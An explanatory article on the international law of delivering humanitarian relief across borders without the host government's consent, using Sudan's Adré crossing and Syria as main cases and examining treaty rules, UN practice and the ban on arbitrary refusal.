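# Cross-border humanitarian aid without the consent of the host government

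## Basic terms of consent, sovereignty and relief

Cross-border humanitarian aid without the consent of the host government is relief, such as food, medicine and shelter, that outsiders bring into a country whose government has not agreed to let them in. The law ordinarily requires that agreement. When a government refuses help that its people need and want, aid agencies and foreign states must choose between staying out, bargaining for entry and going in anyway. They have faced this choice in wars and disasters from Biafra in the late 1960s to Syria, Myanmar and Gaza.

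One such refusal came in February 2024, when Sudan's army-aligned government blocked aid deliveries through Adré, a crossing from Chad into the Sudanese region of Darfur (TRT Afrika, *Aid trucks cross into Sudan's Darfur from Chad after months of blockade*, 2024). The army had been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023, and the RSF held most of Darfur. The army said it feared that weapons would come in with the food, according to Dabanga's *Chad-Sudan border crossing challenges hamper humanitarian efforts*. Adré is the most direct way into Darfur, and trucks that use it can reach the main distribution points within a day. While it was shut, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) got only two convoys through and sent the rest by longer roads, often through militia-controlled areas, according to KTVZ's *Humanitarian aid resumes in Sudan’s war-torn Darfur after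 6-month border closure*. When the government reopened the crossing in August, WFP had supplies for about 500,000 people ready to move. The first trucks carried sorghum, pulses, oil and rice for 13,000 people at risk of famine in Kereneik, in West Darfur.

Sudan's government still permits aid through the Adré border crossing for limited periods. The latest extension runs for three months, to 31 December 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Extends Opening of Adre Border Crossing for Humanitarian Aid* (2026). The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) counted more than 1,300 trucks and over 50,000 tonnes of aid through Adré in the first eight months of the year (*Sudan*, press release, 2 October 2026).

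### Sovereignty and non-intervention

Sudan's government could claim the right to close the Adré crossing because a state has territorial sovereignty, which is authority over its land, coastal waters and airspace, and so over who enters them. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter makes all member states equal in sovereignty and forbids them to use force against one another's territory. It also bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

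States also owe one another a duty of non-intervention. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, set out what this duty covers in 1986, when it ruled on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that a state intervenes wrongfully when it uses coercion to influence choices that another state is entitled to make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Arming rebels is wrongful under this test. The judges had no doubt that strictly humanitarian aid to people in another country, whatever their politics, is lawful, provided that it goes to all in need without discrimination. Aid given only to the contras and their dependants would not have met that condition.

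This passage gives less support to unauthorized aid than it seems to. The judges were considering American help for one side of a civil war, and they did not ask whether a foreign convoy may cross a border that the government has closed. Elsewhere in the judgment, they treated respect for territory as a duty separate from non-intervention, one that a state can breach merely by flying an aircraft over another's land without authorization. A food convoy sent by a foreign state without consent may therefore breach that duty even though it coerces nobody.

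### The organisations and their principles

Much relief comes through UN agencies such as WFP, which answer to member states and routinely deal with governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private Swiss body, but the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on conduct in war, name it as an example of an impartial organisation that may offer its services to the warring sides. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) such as Médecins Sans Frontières are also private. Donor states fund much of this work and occasionally deliver relief themselves.

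When an actor offers relief, its status matters less than its conduct. According to the *Oxford Guidance on the Law Relating to Humanitarian Relief Operations* (2016), anyone able to deliver relief in an exclusively humanitarian and impartial way may offer it, and the offer does not count as interference in the conflict. Dapo Akande and Emanuela-Chiara Gillard of the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) wrote the guidance, a non-binding restatement of the law commissioned by OCHA, after consulting a group of international lawyers. Status matters more when an actor enters a country without consent, because the rules on sovereignty bind states and intergovernmental bodies directly, whereas an NGO breaks at most the domestic law of the country it enters.

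Relief workers expect themselves to follow four principles, which grew out of the Red Cross movement's own. OCHA's *Humanitarian Principles* (2011) defines humanity as addressing suffering wherever it occurs, neutrality as taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies, and impartiality as giving aid by need alone, with the most urgent cases first. Independence means that relief agencies make their own decisions and do not take direction from armies or governments, including the host government. Neutrality and impartiality are easily confused. A medic who treats the wounded of both armies in order of severity is impartial, but she would no longer be neutral if she also publicly supported one army.

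The UN General Assembly endorsed the principles of humanity, neutrality and impartiality in 1991 and added independence in a later resolution, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Principles* (2023). NGOs adopted the principles in a code of conduct they share with the Red Cross movement, according to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. *It's all relative*, an article on the principles' origins, argues that the legal force and content of each principle depend on the source from which an organisation takes it.

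Impartiality is probably the most useful humanitarian principle to a host government at war, because it offers some assurance that a convoy is not supplying the enemy. It also causes the most friction, since relief given according to need will go to people on the enemy's side of the front whenever they are the hungriest.

### Consent, then passage

Under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, a relief operation needs the host government's consent before it begins, but the government may not withhold consent arbitrarily. Once it has consented, it must allow and facilitate the rapid and unimpeded passage of supplies, equipment and staff. Armed groups have the same duty to allow and facilitate passage in the territory they control.

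ELAC's *Oxford Guidance* gives routine administrative examples of facilitation, such as waiving visas or issuing them faster, clearing relief goods through customs outside office hours, putting enough staff in the permit office, and instructing checkpoint staff not to invent requirements. The government may still search consignments for weapons and prescribe routes and hours so that convoys stay clear of military operations. It must use these powers in good faith, not to stop the relief.

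According to ELAC's *The United Nations Security Council and Humanitarian Operations in Syria* (2022), problems arise "most frequently" when states accept an offer of relief and then fail to do what its passage requires. This is a specialist's judgement rather than a count of cases, but the incentive is clear. A flat refusal is public and invites a demand for reasons, whereas a ministry can blame the paperwork when a visa fails to arrive or a checkpoint does not recognise a permit.

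Adré fits neither step neatly. The government shut the best road into Darfur, but WFP's convoys still went in by other routes. A lawyer could call that a refusal of consent to one operation, or a failure to facilitate relief that the government had already admitted. On the second reading, the standard answer to the fear of smuggled weapons is to search the trucks. Sudan's government has moved some way towards this. When it announced the 2026 extension, it thanked the UN for cooperating on a monitoring mechanism at the crossing.

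Gillard (2013) points out in *The law regulating cross-border relief operations* that the duty to facilitate passage arises only once the government has agreed to an operation. An agency that crosses without consent therefore cannot invoke this duty to demand permits or open roads. Its staff are still protected as civilians, and attacking them is as unlawful as it would be if the government had invited them.

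### Routes and kinds of war

Adré is a cross-border route, meaning relief enters directly from a neighbouring country. A cross-line route runs inside one country, from one side's territory into its opponent's. Sudan's warring parties obstructed both kinds of route, and both cited fear of weapons shipments. Eleven months into the war, Dabanga reported that this fear was leading the RSF to hold up aid on the El Fasher road, inside Darfur, while the army refused the route from Chad.

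Neither "cross-border" nor "cross-line" has any legal standing as a term, and the requirement of consent does not depend on the route. The route does affect who can physically stop the trucks. A government can halt a cross-line convoy at its own checkpoint. At a border post held by rebels, it may have no soldiers, so it can assert its right to refuse but cannot enforce it. Lawyers disagree about whether the government's consent is necessary in that situation.

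Whether relief without the host government's consent is lawful depends partly on the type of armed conflict. An international armed conflict is between states, and the law on it also covers military occupation. A non-international armed conflict is between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. Both can occur in one country at the same time. In Syria, the fighting between the government and numerous armed groups was a non-international conflict from 2011 onwards, and an international conflict emerged alongside it when foreign states intervened without the government's consent. Different treaty articles govern relief in the two types of conflict, although Akande and Gillard find the rules essentially the same. Whatever the legal position, relief workers need at least the acquiescence of everyone who controls the territory they cross, because they cannot deliver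 aid if their convoys come under fire.

### What the United Nations can decide

Outside the treaties on war, the usual reference point for consent is the UN General Assembly's *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations* (resolution 46/182), which member states adopted without a vote in December 1991. Under its third guiding principle, states' sovereignty "must be fully respected", and relief "should be provided with the consent of the affected country", in principle after that country appeals for it. The surrounding principles somewhat offset this emphasis on consent by making each state responsible first and foremost for the victims on its territory, calling on states to facilitate the work of impartial organisations, and urging neighbouring countries to help with transit. The resolution also led to the post of emergency relief coordinator,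 whose tasks include negotiating access with the consent of all parties.

The wording of General Assembly resolution 46/182 leaves room for argument. It uses "should", which is weaker than "must", and refers to the "country" in the sentence on consent but the "State" in the principle that follows. It contains no ban on arbitrary refusal, though Gillard argues for reading it in light of other instruments that do. But since the Security Council's intervention in Syria, governments that dislike uninvited relief have cited the resolution to insist on consent. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, so the resolution carries political weight but is not binding in itself.

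Every UN member state has agreed in the Charter to carry out the decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it may order measures short of force, such as an interruption of trade, or take military action if those prove inadequate. The rule against UN intervention in domestic affairs does not prevent such enforcement. The Council can therefore order a government to admit relief, or authorize an operation that the government has refused.

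A decision of this kind needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on Chapter VII measures, so a permanent member can veto a binding decision about a war in which its own forces are fighting.

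The Council has rarely used these powers to get relief in. The vast majority of its calls for access are non-binding appeals, made on the assumption that the government must consent. Its binding measures for Bosnia and Somalia in the early 1990s focused on making deliveries secure and did not oblige the state to consent to them. As of 2022, the Council had set aside the consent requirement only once, for Syria in 2014.

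People who defend uninvited relief sometimes appeal to the responsibility to protect (R2P), a commitment that heads of state and government made at a UN summit in 2005. Its text, reproduced in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, makes each state responsible for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The leaders said they were prepared to act collectively through the Security Council, case by case, where peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their populations. The commitment is political, leaves the veto intact and does not authorise any state or agency to act alone. It does not cover hunger or storms in themselves, though a government that deliberately starves civilians may be committing one of the listed crimes. Gillard separates relief from R2P largely for this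 reason, since relief is about supplies and R2P is about stopping atrocities.

### Whom does a crossing wrong?

Suppose a convoy carries food across a closed border. The drivers are unarmed and force nobody to do anything, and the people on the other side are glad to see them. Does the crossing wrong anyone, and if so, whom?

If a convoy that enters without consent wrongs anyone, the obvious candidate is the host government, since the law lets it decide who enters. Yet Akande and Gillard count a state's responsibility for the needs of its people as an essential element of sovereignty. A government that neither feeds its people nor lets others feed them is relying on one part of sovereignty while neglecting another. Its right to refuse entry still does not lapse in law, and ELAC's Syria analysis concedes that, perhaps counter-intuitively, even an unlawful refusal does not entitle outsiders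 to go in. In law, then, states and UN bodies can wrong a government that is itself in the wrong. Whether they also wrong it morally depends on whether a government's control of its border has value in its own right or only as a means of looking after the people inside.

Civilians in government-held areas may have a better complaint. A government that cannot stop a convoy at a rebel-held border can still punish the agency by refusing visas or expelling staff, and these civilians then receive less aid because of a convoy they did not welcome and were not asked about. An agency that can foresee this harm has to take it into account, even though the government causes it. Gillard lists such repercussions among the reasons why most humanitarian organisations treat crossing without consent as a policy decision that the law informs but does not settle.

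A rule that lets aid cross a border without consent may also affect people whose borders someone later wants to cross for worse reasons. In 1949 the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's claim that it had a right to intervene in Albanian waters, where it had swept mines without permission, to secure evidence. The judges observed that such a right had led to serious abuses in the past and would in practice belong to the most powerful states. By this reasoning, a rule permitting a crossing could be a bad rule even if that crossing wronged nobody. The judges were considering warships, however. To extend their reasoning to food aid, one has to show either that governments cannot reliably tell real relief from a pretext, or that an exception for relief would not stay confined to relief. The record of past crossings can support or undermine both claims.

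## Whose permission the laws of war require

An aid truck leaving Chad for Darfur may need the agreement of Chad, of Sudan's government and of the armed group that holds the road ahead. Whose agreement the law requires depends on the kind of war. The main rules for wars between states are Articles 23 and 59 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) and Article 70 of Additional Protocol I (1977). The main rules for civil wars are Article 18(2) of Additional Protocol II (1977) and Common Article 3, so called because it appears in all four Geneva Conventions.

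### Passage through a blockade

Article 23 of the Fourth Geneva Convention obliges a state to let certain goods through to an enemy's civilians, for instance past a blockade. Medical supplies and religious objects must pass if they are for civilians. Food, clothing and tonics must pass only if they are for children under fifteen, expectant mothers or maternity cases, so a navy could turn back flour meant for anyone else without breaching the article's wording. The article covers only the civilians of another state, so it does not oblige a government to admit food for its own citizens.

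Even this limited duty has exceptions. A state may refuse passage if it has serious reasons to fear that the goods will be diverted, that controls on them will not work, or that the enemy's war effort or economy will gain a definite advantage from them. The last exception is the broadest because it includes indirect gains. Imported cloth might free a mill to make uniforms, so a determined commander could object to it. According to Just Security's *Significantly Diminished*, powerful states insisted on the exceptions in 1949 because they were not ready to give up deprivation as a means of coercion. The ICRC's first commentary on the Convention, published in 1958 under Jean Pictet, conceded that critics were right that the exceptions left blockading powers too much discretion.

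The ICRC published a new Commentary in October 2025 after five years of research and consultations, according to its *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025). The Commentary describes Article 23 as "significantly diminished" in importance. Article 70 of Protocol I covers relief for all civilians and does not repeat Article 23's exceptions, so the Commentary concludes that those exceptions no longer apply where the Protocol does. It adds that the rule in Article 70 has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, so the exceptions should have lapsed for states outside the Protocol too. A government outside the Protocol that wants to keep the exceptions will contest that last step. ICRC commentaries influence lawyers but do not bind states.

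States still have some control under this reading. Article 23 lets them require that a Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after one side's interests in the other's territory, supervise the distribution. According to the Commentary, a state cannot turn relief away because no Protecting Power exists, since the ICRC or another impartial organisation can supervise instead.

Article 23 applies to all consignments of the listed goods, including commercial ones, whereas the later rules on access cover only humanitarian relief. The Commentary therefore implies that the 1949 exceptions still apply to a trader's grain ship, which could be a serious gap in a country that buys most of its food abroad. Just Security argues that the ban on starving civilians as a method of warfare fills this gap, because it protects every consignment regardless of sender.

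Some lawyers still treat Article 23 as fully in force, as it was in 1949. The Lieber Institute's *Applicability of Article 23 of the Fourth Geneva Convention to Gaza*, published by a law-of-war centre at West Point, the US military academy, reads the article as excluding fuel and as giving commanders broad discretion to refuse any supplies that they seriously fear Hamas fighters could use. Fuel is indeed missing from the article's list, but the argument about discretion holds only if Article 23 is still the governing rule, which the new Commentary denies.

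Marina Sharpe, who teaches international law at a Canadian military college, calls the Commentary's treatment of Article 23 "both an important clarification and a missed opportunity" in *Article 23 and Humanitarian Relief* (2026). The similarly mixed assessment in Just Security welcomes the finding that the exceptions are obsolete, but says the ICRC should have added that medical supplies must pass even when some will go to healthy soldiers. This matters for vaccines, for example, because unvaccinated soldiers can infect the civilians around them.

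### Occupied territory

Under Article 59, if the people of an occupied territory are "inadequately supplied", the occupying power "shall agree to relief schemes" and facilitate those schemes by all the means at its disposal. The occupier must first try to supply the population itself, as the ICRC's *IHL and Humanitarian Assistance* explains, and its duty to admit outside relief arises when it cannot. Article 59 has no exceptions like those in Article 23. According to the new Commentary, it also covers soldiers of the occupied state who remain in the territory.

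According to Akande and Gillard in ELAC's *Oxford Guidance*, the occupier's powers are limited to setting technical arrangements and choosing which organisations do the work, provided that those organisations meet the population's needs in a principled way. The rule is probably this strict because an occupier is not sovereign over the land it controls, so it cannot appeal to sovereignty to keep relief out.

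In *Complying with IHL in large-scale conflicts* (2025), Policinski, a legal adviser at the ICRC, notes that even states outside the war must let relief for occupied territory cross their land, though they may check it. The Convention also exempts such relief from taxes and customs duties unless the territory's economy needs the revenue. Citing the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of October 2025, Policinski adds that a state may restrict relief for military reasons only temporarily and in a limited area.

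### The host government's agreement

Article 70 of Protocol I comes closest to a general right to relief outside occupied territory. When civilians are not adequately supplied, impartial relief actions "shall be undertaken" and may serve the whole population, but they are "subject to the agreement of the Parties concerned in such relief actions". The party chiefly concerned is the state where the relief will arrive. Its enemy's agreement is needed only if the route crosses ground the enemy controls, so an invaded country can bring in food across a friendly border without the invader's permission.

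Negotiators added the consent condition late in the talks to protect the sovereignty of the receiving state. It is hard to reconcile with the word "shall", because the obligation would be empty if a government could refuse for any reason. The German delegation addressed this by stating that parties would not have "absolute and unlimited freedom to refuse" and would need valid reasons. According to Gillard, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and the Netherlands supported this understanding and no delegation opposed it. The ban on arbitrary refusal comes from this understanding.

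Governments were much warier of rules for civil wars. Article 18 of Protocol II was one of the most hotly debated provisions at the conference that adopted both Protocols, because states that opposed any regulation of internal conflicts often equated foreign relief with foreign support for a rebellion. Under the agreed text, when civilians suffer "undue hardship" for lack of essential supplies, relief actions "shall be undertaken subject to the consent of the High Contracting Party concerned". A High Contracting Party is a state that has joined the treaty, so an armed group cannot be one.

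The Lieber Institute's analysis of Gaza observes that Article 18 places no specific limits on a party's right to refuse. The wording contains none, but the drafting record suggests that the right is limited, since Belgium and Germany made comments about this article similar to those about Article 70.

Common Article 3 is older and much shorter than the Protocols' rules. Its one sentence on relief allows an impartial humanitarian body to "offer its services to the Parties to the conflict", but does not specify whose acceptance counts. The Protocols' rules apply once supplies have run short, while Common Article 3 does not require that anybody be in need when the offer is made. Sharpe argues in the Lieber Institute's *Humanitarian Assistance in International Law* (2026) that this lets organisations act earlier, while clinics and water systems still work, and that a government could not refuse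 an offer merely because there was no acute need yet. Sharpe criticises the ICRC's new Commentary for tying its analysis of consent to unmet needs even where the treaty does not.

### Rebel-held territory within reach of a border

If rebels hold a border post and a convoy from the neighbouring country can reach the towns behind it without passing any government soldiers, do the laws of war still require the host government's consent?

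Lawyers who think the host government's consent is not required rely mainly on Common Article 3. An armed group is one of "the Parties to the conflict", so an impartial organisation may offer it relief, and if the group accepts, they argue, the operation can go ahead even if the government objects. Article 10 of the Fourth Convention, which concerns wars between states, offers them some support because it makes humanitarian work "subject to the consent of the Parties to the conflict concerned". The sentence in Common Article 3 includes no such condition, although Sharpe treats consent as necessary under both.

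The weakness of this argument is that it treats silence about consent as permission. Akande and Gillard find it difficult to read the silence that way because an operation without the state's consent would intrude so far on its sovereignty. The argument also helps only the impartial humanitarian bodies mentioned in Common Article 3. A foreign government sending its own trucks would have to satisfy Article 18(2).

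Article 18(2) is the main support for the opposing view, that the host government must always agree. It requires the consent of a state, and in most civil wars the host is the only state fighting. Lawyers on the other side reply that it requires the consent only of the state "concerned", and that a convoy which stays out of government-held territory does not concern the government. Akande and Gillard doubt this. A state surely has an interest in what outsiders do on its territory, even in a part it has lost. And if some operations concerned no state, the article's reference to "the" state concerned would be redundant.

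The word "concerned" also counts against their reading, because the drafters could have left it out if the host state were always concerned. The *Oxford Guidance* itself gives an armed group that controls territory a responsibility to meet civilians' needs there when the state does not. If only the state can consent, the group must see that people are fed but has no authority to accept food for them. The decision rests with a government that may want them to go without. In Syria, according to ELAC, the government believed that depriving civilians in opposition areas of relief would weaken their support for the groups it was fighting.

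Akande and Gillard argue that relief always requires the host government's consent, but that the government has fewer grounds for refusing when the relief is for people in rebel-held areas. This is a sensible compromise, but it does not appear in the wording of Article 18(2). They derive it from the general principles of a state's sovereignty over its territory and its responsibility for the people who live there.

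On the text alone, the host government's claim is stronger under Protocol II than under Common Article 3, which leaves the matter open. An NGO or the ICRC therefore has a better legal argument than a foreign state for relying on an armed group's consent. In a general summary of the rules, Sharpe (2026) assigns the duty to consent to "the conflict party in control of civilians in need", which in a rebel-held town would be the rebels. Sharpe does not apply the phrase to this dispute.

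The ICRC (2025) holds confidential talks with armed groups to get aid into areas they control, and connects this work to its mandate under Common Article 3. These talks show that an armed group's agreement matters, but not that it is enough on its own, because the ICRC may have the government's agreement too.

Both sides also tend to assume that territorial control is clear and stable. Gillard warns that people discussing cross-border relief sometimes picture a united opposition with firm control of a well-defined area. That was roughly true of the Vanni, a part of Sri Lanka that the Tamil Tigers held from the 1990s until 2009. Usually the front moves, civilians move with it, and a route that avoids government territory one month may cross it the next.

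### The UN's legal note on Syria

The UN settled the question for its own agencies on 21 March 2013, in a note from its chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, to its head of political affairs, Jeffrey Feltman. ELAC reproduces the main passages. O'Brien wrote that, as a matter of principle, the UN requires a state's consent to operate on its territory. The UN could deal with opposition authorities as long as this implied no formal recognition, and in practice it might need their consent too. Operations that the Syrian government had already agreed to could continue, even in opposition-held areas, but the UN had to get the government's approval before starting new ones.

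The distinction between existing and new operations favoured the government. Few humanitarian organisations had been in Syria before the war, and the UN agencies and international NGOs that were there had mostly done development work. Much of the aid that people in opposition areas needed therefore required new operations, which the government could block by withholding approval.

O'Brien's note, which did not discuss the competing readings of the treaties, also affected organisations outside the UN. ELAC describes a "chilling effect" on those that carried out UN projects or took part in UN coordination. UN agencies concluded that they could not fund groups working without the Syrian government's consent, or even support them indirectly through coordination. A small NGO that crossed from Turkey risked losing UN money and information, although O'Brien's instruction was not addressed to it.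 The ICRC and Médecins Sans Frontières were free to decide for themselves.

In April 2014, a number of international lawyers publicly contradicted the UN's position in a letter to *The Guardian*, headlined "There is no legal barrier to UN cross-border operations in Syria". They asserted that such operations did not need the government's consent. The letter could not settle the question, because the treaties allow more than one reading, but it made it harder to present the UN's policy as the only lawful course. That July, the Security Council passed resolution 2165, which authorized UN agencies and their partners to cross without Syria's consent. The resolution does not prove either side right, because the Council may have acted either because the law required consent or because the UN would not move while lawyers disagreed.

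### Who opens and closes Adré

The same dispute applies to the Adré crossing, which Sudan's government closed in 2024 although the government had lost most of the territory behind it to the RSF. Lawyers who accept an armed group's consent under Common Article 3 would say that an impartial organisation needed only the RSF's agreement, as long as its trucks stayed on RSF-held roads. Akande and Gillard's view implies that the organisation still needed the government's consent, but that the government had fewer grounds for refusing.

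The World Food Programme used other roads until the government reopened the crossing, rather than making the closure a test case. This fits the principle in O'Brien's note, although she was writing about Syria. Her distinction between existing and new operations is harder to apply to Sudan, because the government closed one road to an operation it had already admitted.

The Sudanese government's current permission to use the Adré crossing from Chad began on 1 October. It followed an earlier extension that The North Africa Post's *Sudan extends Adré border crossing opening with Chad for three more months* (2026) reported at the start of July. According to allAfrica, Sudan's foreign ministry required aid organisations to follow national law as well as international humanitarian law under the latest permission, and called for further administrative and technical arrangements to strengthen oversight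 at the crossing.

The UN welcomed the October extension and called Adré a vital lifeline for Darfur, according to Alwihda Info's *L'ONU salue le maintien de l'ouverture du point de passage d'Adré* (2026). The UN's gratitude is understandable, given how much aid uses the crossing, but it also reinforces the government's claim that the crossing is open by its permission. Each short renewal gives the ministry another chance to add terms or refuse. If the government lets permission lapse at the end of December, relief agencies will have to choose between taking the longer roads and crossing at Adré without consent.

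## When a refusal is arbitrary, and what follows

A government may refuse relief, but not arbitrarily. The treaty articles on relief do not contain the word "arbitrary". Lawyers derived the ban from the wording of the 1977 Protocols, the negotiators' statements about that wording, and later statements by states and UN bodies.

### How lawyers derived the ban

Both Protocols state that relief actions "shall be undertaken" but make them "subject to" the agreement or consent of the state concerned. If either phrase were read as absolute, the other would have no effect. *Arbitrary Withholding of Consent to Humanitarian Relief Operations in Armed Conflict* (Akande and Gillard, 2016) relies on the principle of effectiveness, a rule of treaty interpretation that forbids readings which make part of a text redundant. Both phrases keep some effect if outsiders must ask for the government's consent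 and the government needs an acceptable reason to refuse.

This argument shows that some limit exists, but not where it lies. Both phrases would also have a meaning if states were only banned from refusing in bad faith, or if they could refuse only when nobody was in need. The drafting record narrows the choice. The German statement that parties would not have unlimited freedom to refuse also contrasted "valid reasons" with "arbitrary or capricious ones", which is where lawyers got the word "arbitrary". Michael Bothe, the delegate who made the statement, later co-wrote a commentary on the Protocols, in which he concluded that a state has to grant consent as a matter of principle but can refuse for "valid and compelling reasons", which may include imperative military necessity. Bothe knew the negotiations well, but he was not a neutral judge of what his own statement had achieved.

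Later texts made the ban explicit. The Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement, a non-binding 1998 UN document on people who flee within their own country, provide that consent "shall not be arbitrarily withheld". The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, adopted a similar rule in 2003, and the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, wrote a parallel one for disasters. In February 2014 the Security Council stated in a resolution on Syria that arbitrary denial of access "can constitute a violation" of international humanitarian law, and it repeated this for Yemen in 2015.

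Akande and Gillard conclude from this evidence that the ban on arbitrary refusal is generally accepted. But most of these texts do not bind states, and the word "can" is cautious. The evidence from customary law is also thinner than it is usually presented. The ICRC's study of custom, reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *Rule 55. Access for Humanitarian Relief to Civilians in Need*, says that most of the practice it collected does not mention consent. It calls the need for consent self-evident and adds that a party must not refuse on arbitrary grounds.

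### Unmet need and an impartial offer

The ban on arbitrary refusal applies only when civilians lack essential supplies that the party responsible for them is failing to provide, and someone who can deliver relief in an exclusively humanitarian and impartial way has offered it. A government that meets its people's needs can therefore turn every agency away, and one that has accepted enough help from elsewhere can refuse a further offer. Akande and Gillard base their analysis on what civilians need, not on any entitlement of relief organisations, so a government may choose among competent agencies. If no other help is available, they see a strong presumption that a refusal is arbitrary.

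A government that wants to keep relief out has a reason to deny that people need it. Akande and Gillard argue that denying the need without a proper assessment is itself a sign that the refusal is arbitrary. This is right in principle but hard to apply, because an agency that cannot enter an area will often lack the figures to contradict the government.

### What makes a refusal arbitrary

The legal meaning of "arbitrary" is wider than the everyday sense of acting on a whim, so a ministry can calculate a refusal carefully and still refuse arbitrarily. Akande and Gillard take much of their definition from human rights cases about detention and police killings. They also cite a World Trade Organization ruling that discrimination can result from a rational decision and still be arbitrary. From these sources they draw three tests, and a refusal is arbitrary if it fails any one of them.

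A refusal is arbitrary if it violates another obligation that the state owes to the affected civilians. The clearest example is a government that keeps food out to starve them, since both Protocols ban starvation as a method of warfare. ELAC's *Oxford Guidance* also lists refusals that punish civilians for what an armed group has done, and refusals aimed at regions whose ethnic group the government suspects of favouring the enemy.

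The Guidance counts a refusal as arbitrary if it denies people the minimum core of their rights to food, health care and an adequate standard of living. This ground could make the rest of the definition redundant, because almost any refusal that leaves a serious need unmet might breach one of those rights. Akande and Gillard acknowledge that there is little guidance on exactly when a refusal breaches them.

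**Necessity and proportionality.** This test assumes that the government has a legitimate reason, for instance that foreign staff would get in the way of a military operation. The restriction must then last no longer, cover no more area and block no more goods than that reason requires. Fighting that justifies closing an area to aid in the first week may no longer justify it once the people behind the front are in severe need.

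**Unreasonableness, injustice or unpredictability.** A government fails this test if it refuses out of national pride, for the good of the regime or because of its political orientation. It also fails if its only reason is state sovereignty, even though sovereignty is why the law requires consent. If a government gives no reasons, outsiders may presume that the refusal is arbitrary until the government shows otherwise. One published decision covering all offers can be enough, without individual replies.

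*Arbitrary Withholding of Consent to Humanitarian Relief in Non-international Armed Conflict* (Veerakatty, 2024) uses four categories, one of which is the lack of any legitimate aim. Akande and Gillard cover illegitimate aims under unreasonableness, so the two schemes should usually lead to the same result.

The ICRC's casebook notes a suggestion for a stricter rule, under which a state may refuse only if civilians do not need the relief or the body offering it cannot act impartially. Agencies would find this rule much easier to apply. But it excludes military reasons for refusal, which Bothe thought the negotiators had accepted, and few commanders would obey a rule that required them to let a convoy through a battle.

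### Three invented refusals

In a hypothetical case, rebels hold a town surrounded by government-controlled countryside. The town's hospital is short of supplies, food is running low, and an impartial agency has offered to bring in both.

The government first bars surgical supplies because surgeons might use them on wounded rebels, although the same supplies would also treat civilians. This refusal is arbitrary because it breaches another duty. Wounded and sick people, including enemy fighters, must receive the care their condition requires, and nobody may distinguish between them on non-medical grounds. The government's reason relies on a distinction the law forbids, so no balancing of interests is needed. If the government instead argued that the rebels would steal the anaesthetics and sell them, that would be a permissible concern, but it would have to explain why an escort or a check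 on the hospital's stocks would not address it.

Next, the government halts all convoys on the main road for 72 hours because of fighting there. This is probably lawful because the aim is legitimate, the halt has a set end, and the government has given a reason that outsiders can check. That conclusion changes if the government also closes a second, quiet road, or if it refuses even a short pause to deliver insulin to patients in the town who will run out on the first day. It also changes if the government renews the halt every three days for two months. Each renewal might look reasonable alone, but together they would exceed what the fighting requires, and no agency could plan around them.

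Strictly speaking, halting an operation after the government has agreed to it restricts passage rather than withholding consent, but the outcome is much the same. ELAC's guidance allows limits on the movement of relief staff only for imperative military necessity, and only temporarily.

In the final case, soldiers find rifles under the flour in the agency's trucks. If the agency put them there, its offer fails the precondition that aid be exclusively humanitarian, and the government may send the agency away without being arbitrary. If a driver smuggled them without the agency's knowledge, the case for expelling the whole organisation is weaker, since the government could dismiss the driver and search future loads. Either way, the government may not use the discovery to exclude every other agency, because their offers still satisfy the preconditions and the town still needs food.

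Sudan closed the Adré crossing for about six months in 2024 and let almost no convoys through. The army had a legitimate concern about weapons shipments, but the closure probably failed the test of necessity unless the government could show that searches at the border would not have worked.

### Objections to the definition

Just Security's *Oxford Guidance on Humanitarian Relief Operations* points out that the treaties neither use nor define the term "arbitrary denial". The ICRC brought the word "arbitrary" into use through its commentary on Protocol I, but now mostly speaks of "unlawful denial". Just Security prefers the newer phrase because "arbitrary" is an odd word for a government's deliberate plan to starve a town. "Unlawful denial" also fits more easily with a narrow rule, under which a refusal is wrongful only if it breaches some other obligation. A government with a lawful but trivial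 reason would then have less to fear.

Just Security also argues that the definition is circular. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crime of starvation includes wilfully impeding relief "as provided for under the Geneva Conventions". Since the law permits some refusals, a prosecutor must determine whether the refusal was arbitrary, and under the definition it was arbitrary if the government meant to starve people. This circularity is real, but a prosecutor could get around it by proving the intention to starve from other evidence, such as orders to burn crops or shut off wells. The refusal would then be arbitrary under the definition.

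A more practical difficulty is that starvation is an extreme condition, whereas the rules on relief apply as soon as civilians are inadequately supplied. Many refusals will leave people hungry and ill but not starving, and whether those refusals are arbitrary will depend on the vaguer tests.

The *Oxford Guidance* is non-binding and does not represent the official position of the UN or OCHA. It also does not record which of the consulted experts disagreed with which conclusion. Just Security calls it regrettable that OCHA did not adopt the guidance as its own, because lawyers often cite statements by UN bodies as evidence of customary international law, while an expert report counts only as scholarship. Marco Sassoli, one of the experts consulted, had doubted the whole exercise, warning that it is not very efficient to open a negotiation by telling a minister or a general that he is acting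 arbitrarily.

In civil wars, the ban on arbitrary refusal is disputed. Vanhullebusch (2025), in *The Case for a Prohibition on Arbitrary Denial of Humanitarian Relief*, argues that it is not yet established law there, because Article 18(2) of Protocol II gives only the state the right to accept or reject an offer of relief. Vanhullebusch argues that a ban on abusing this right needs the same legal basis for all warring parties, so states should amend the Protocol to give armed groups the right too, but admits that this is politically unlikely for now.

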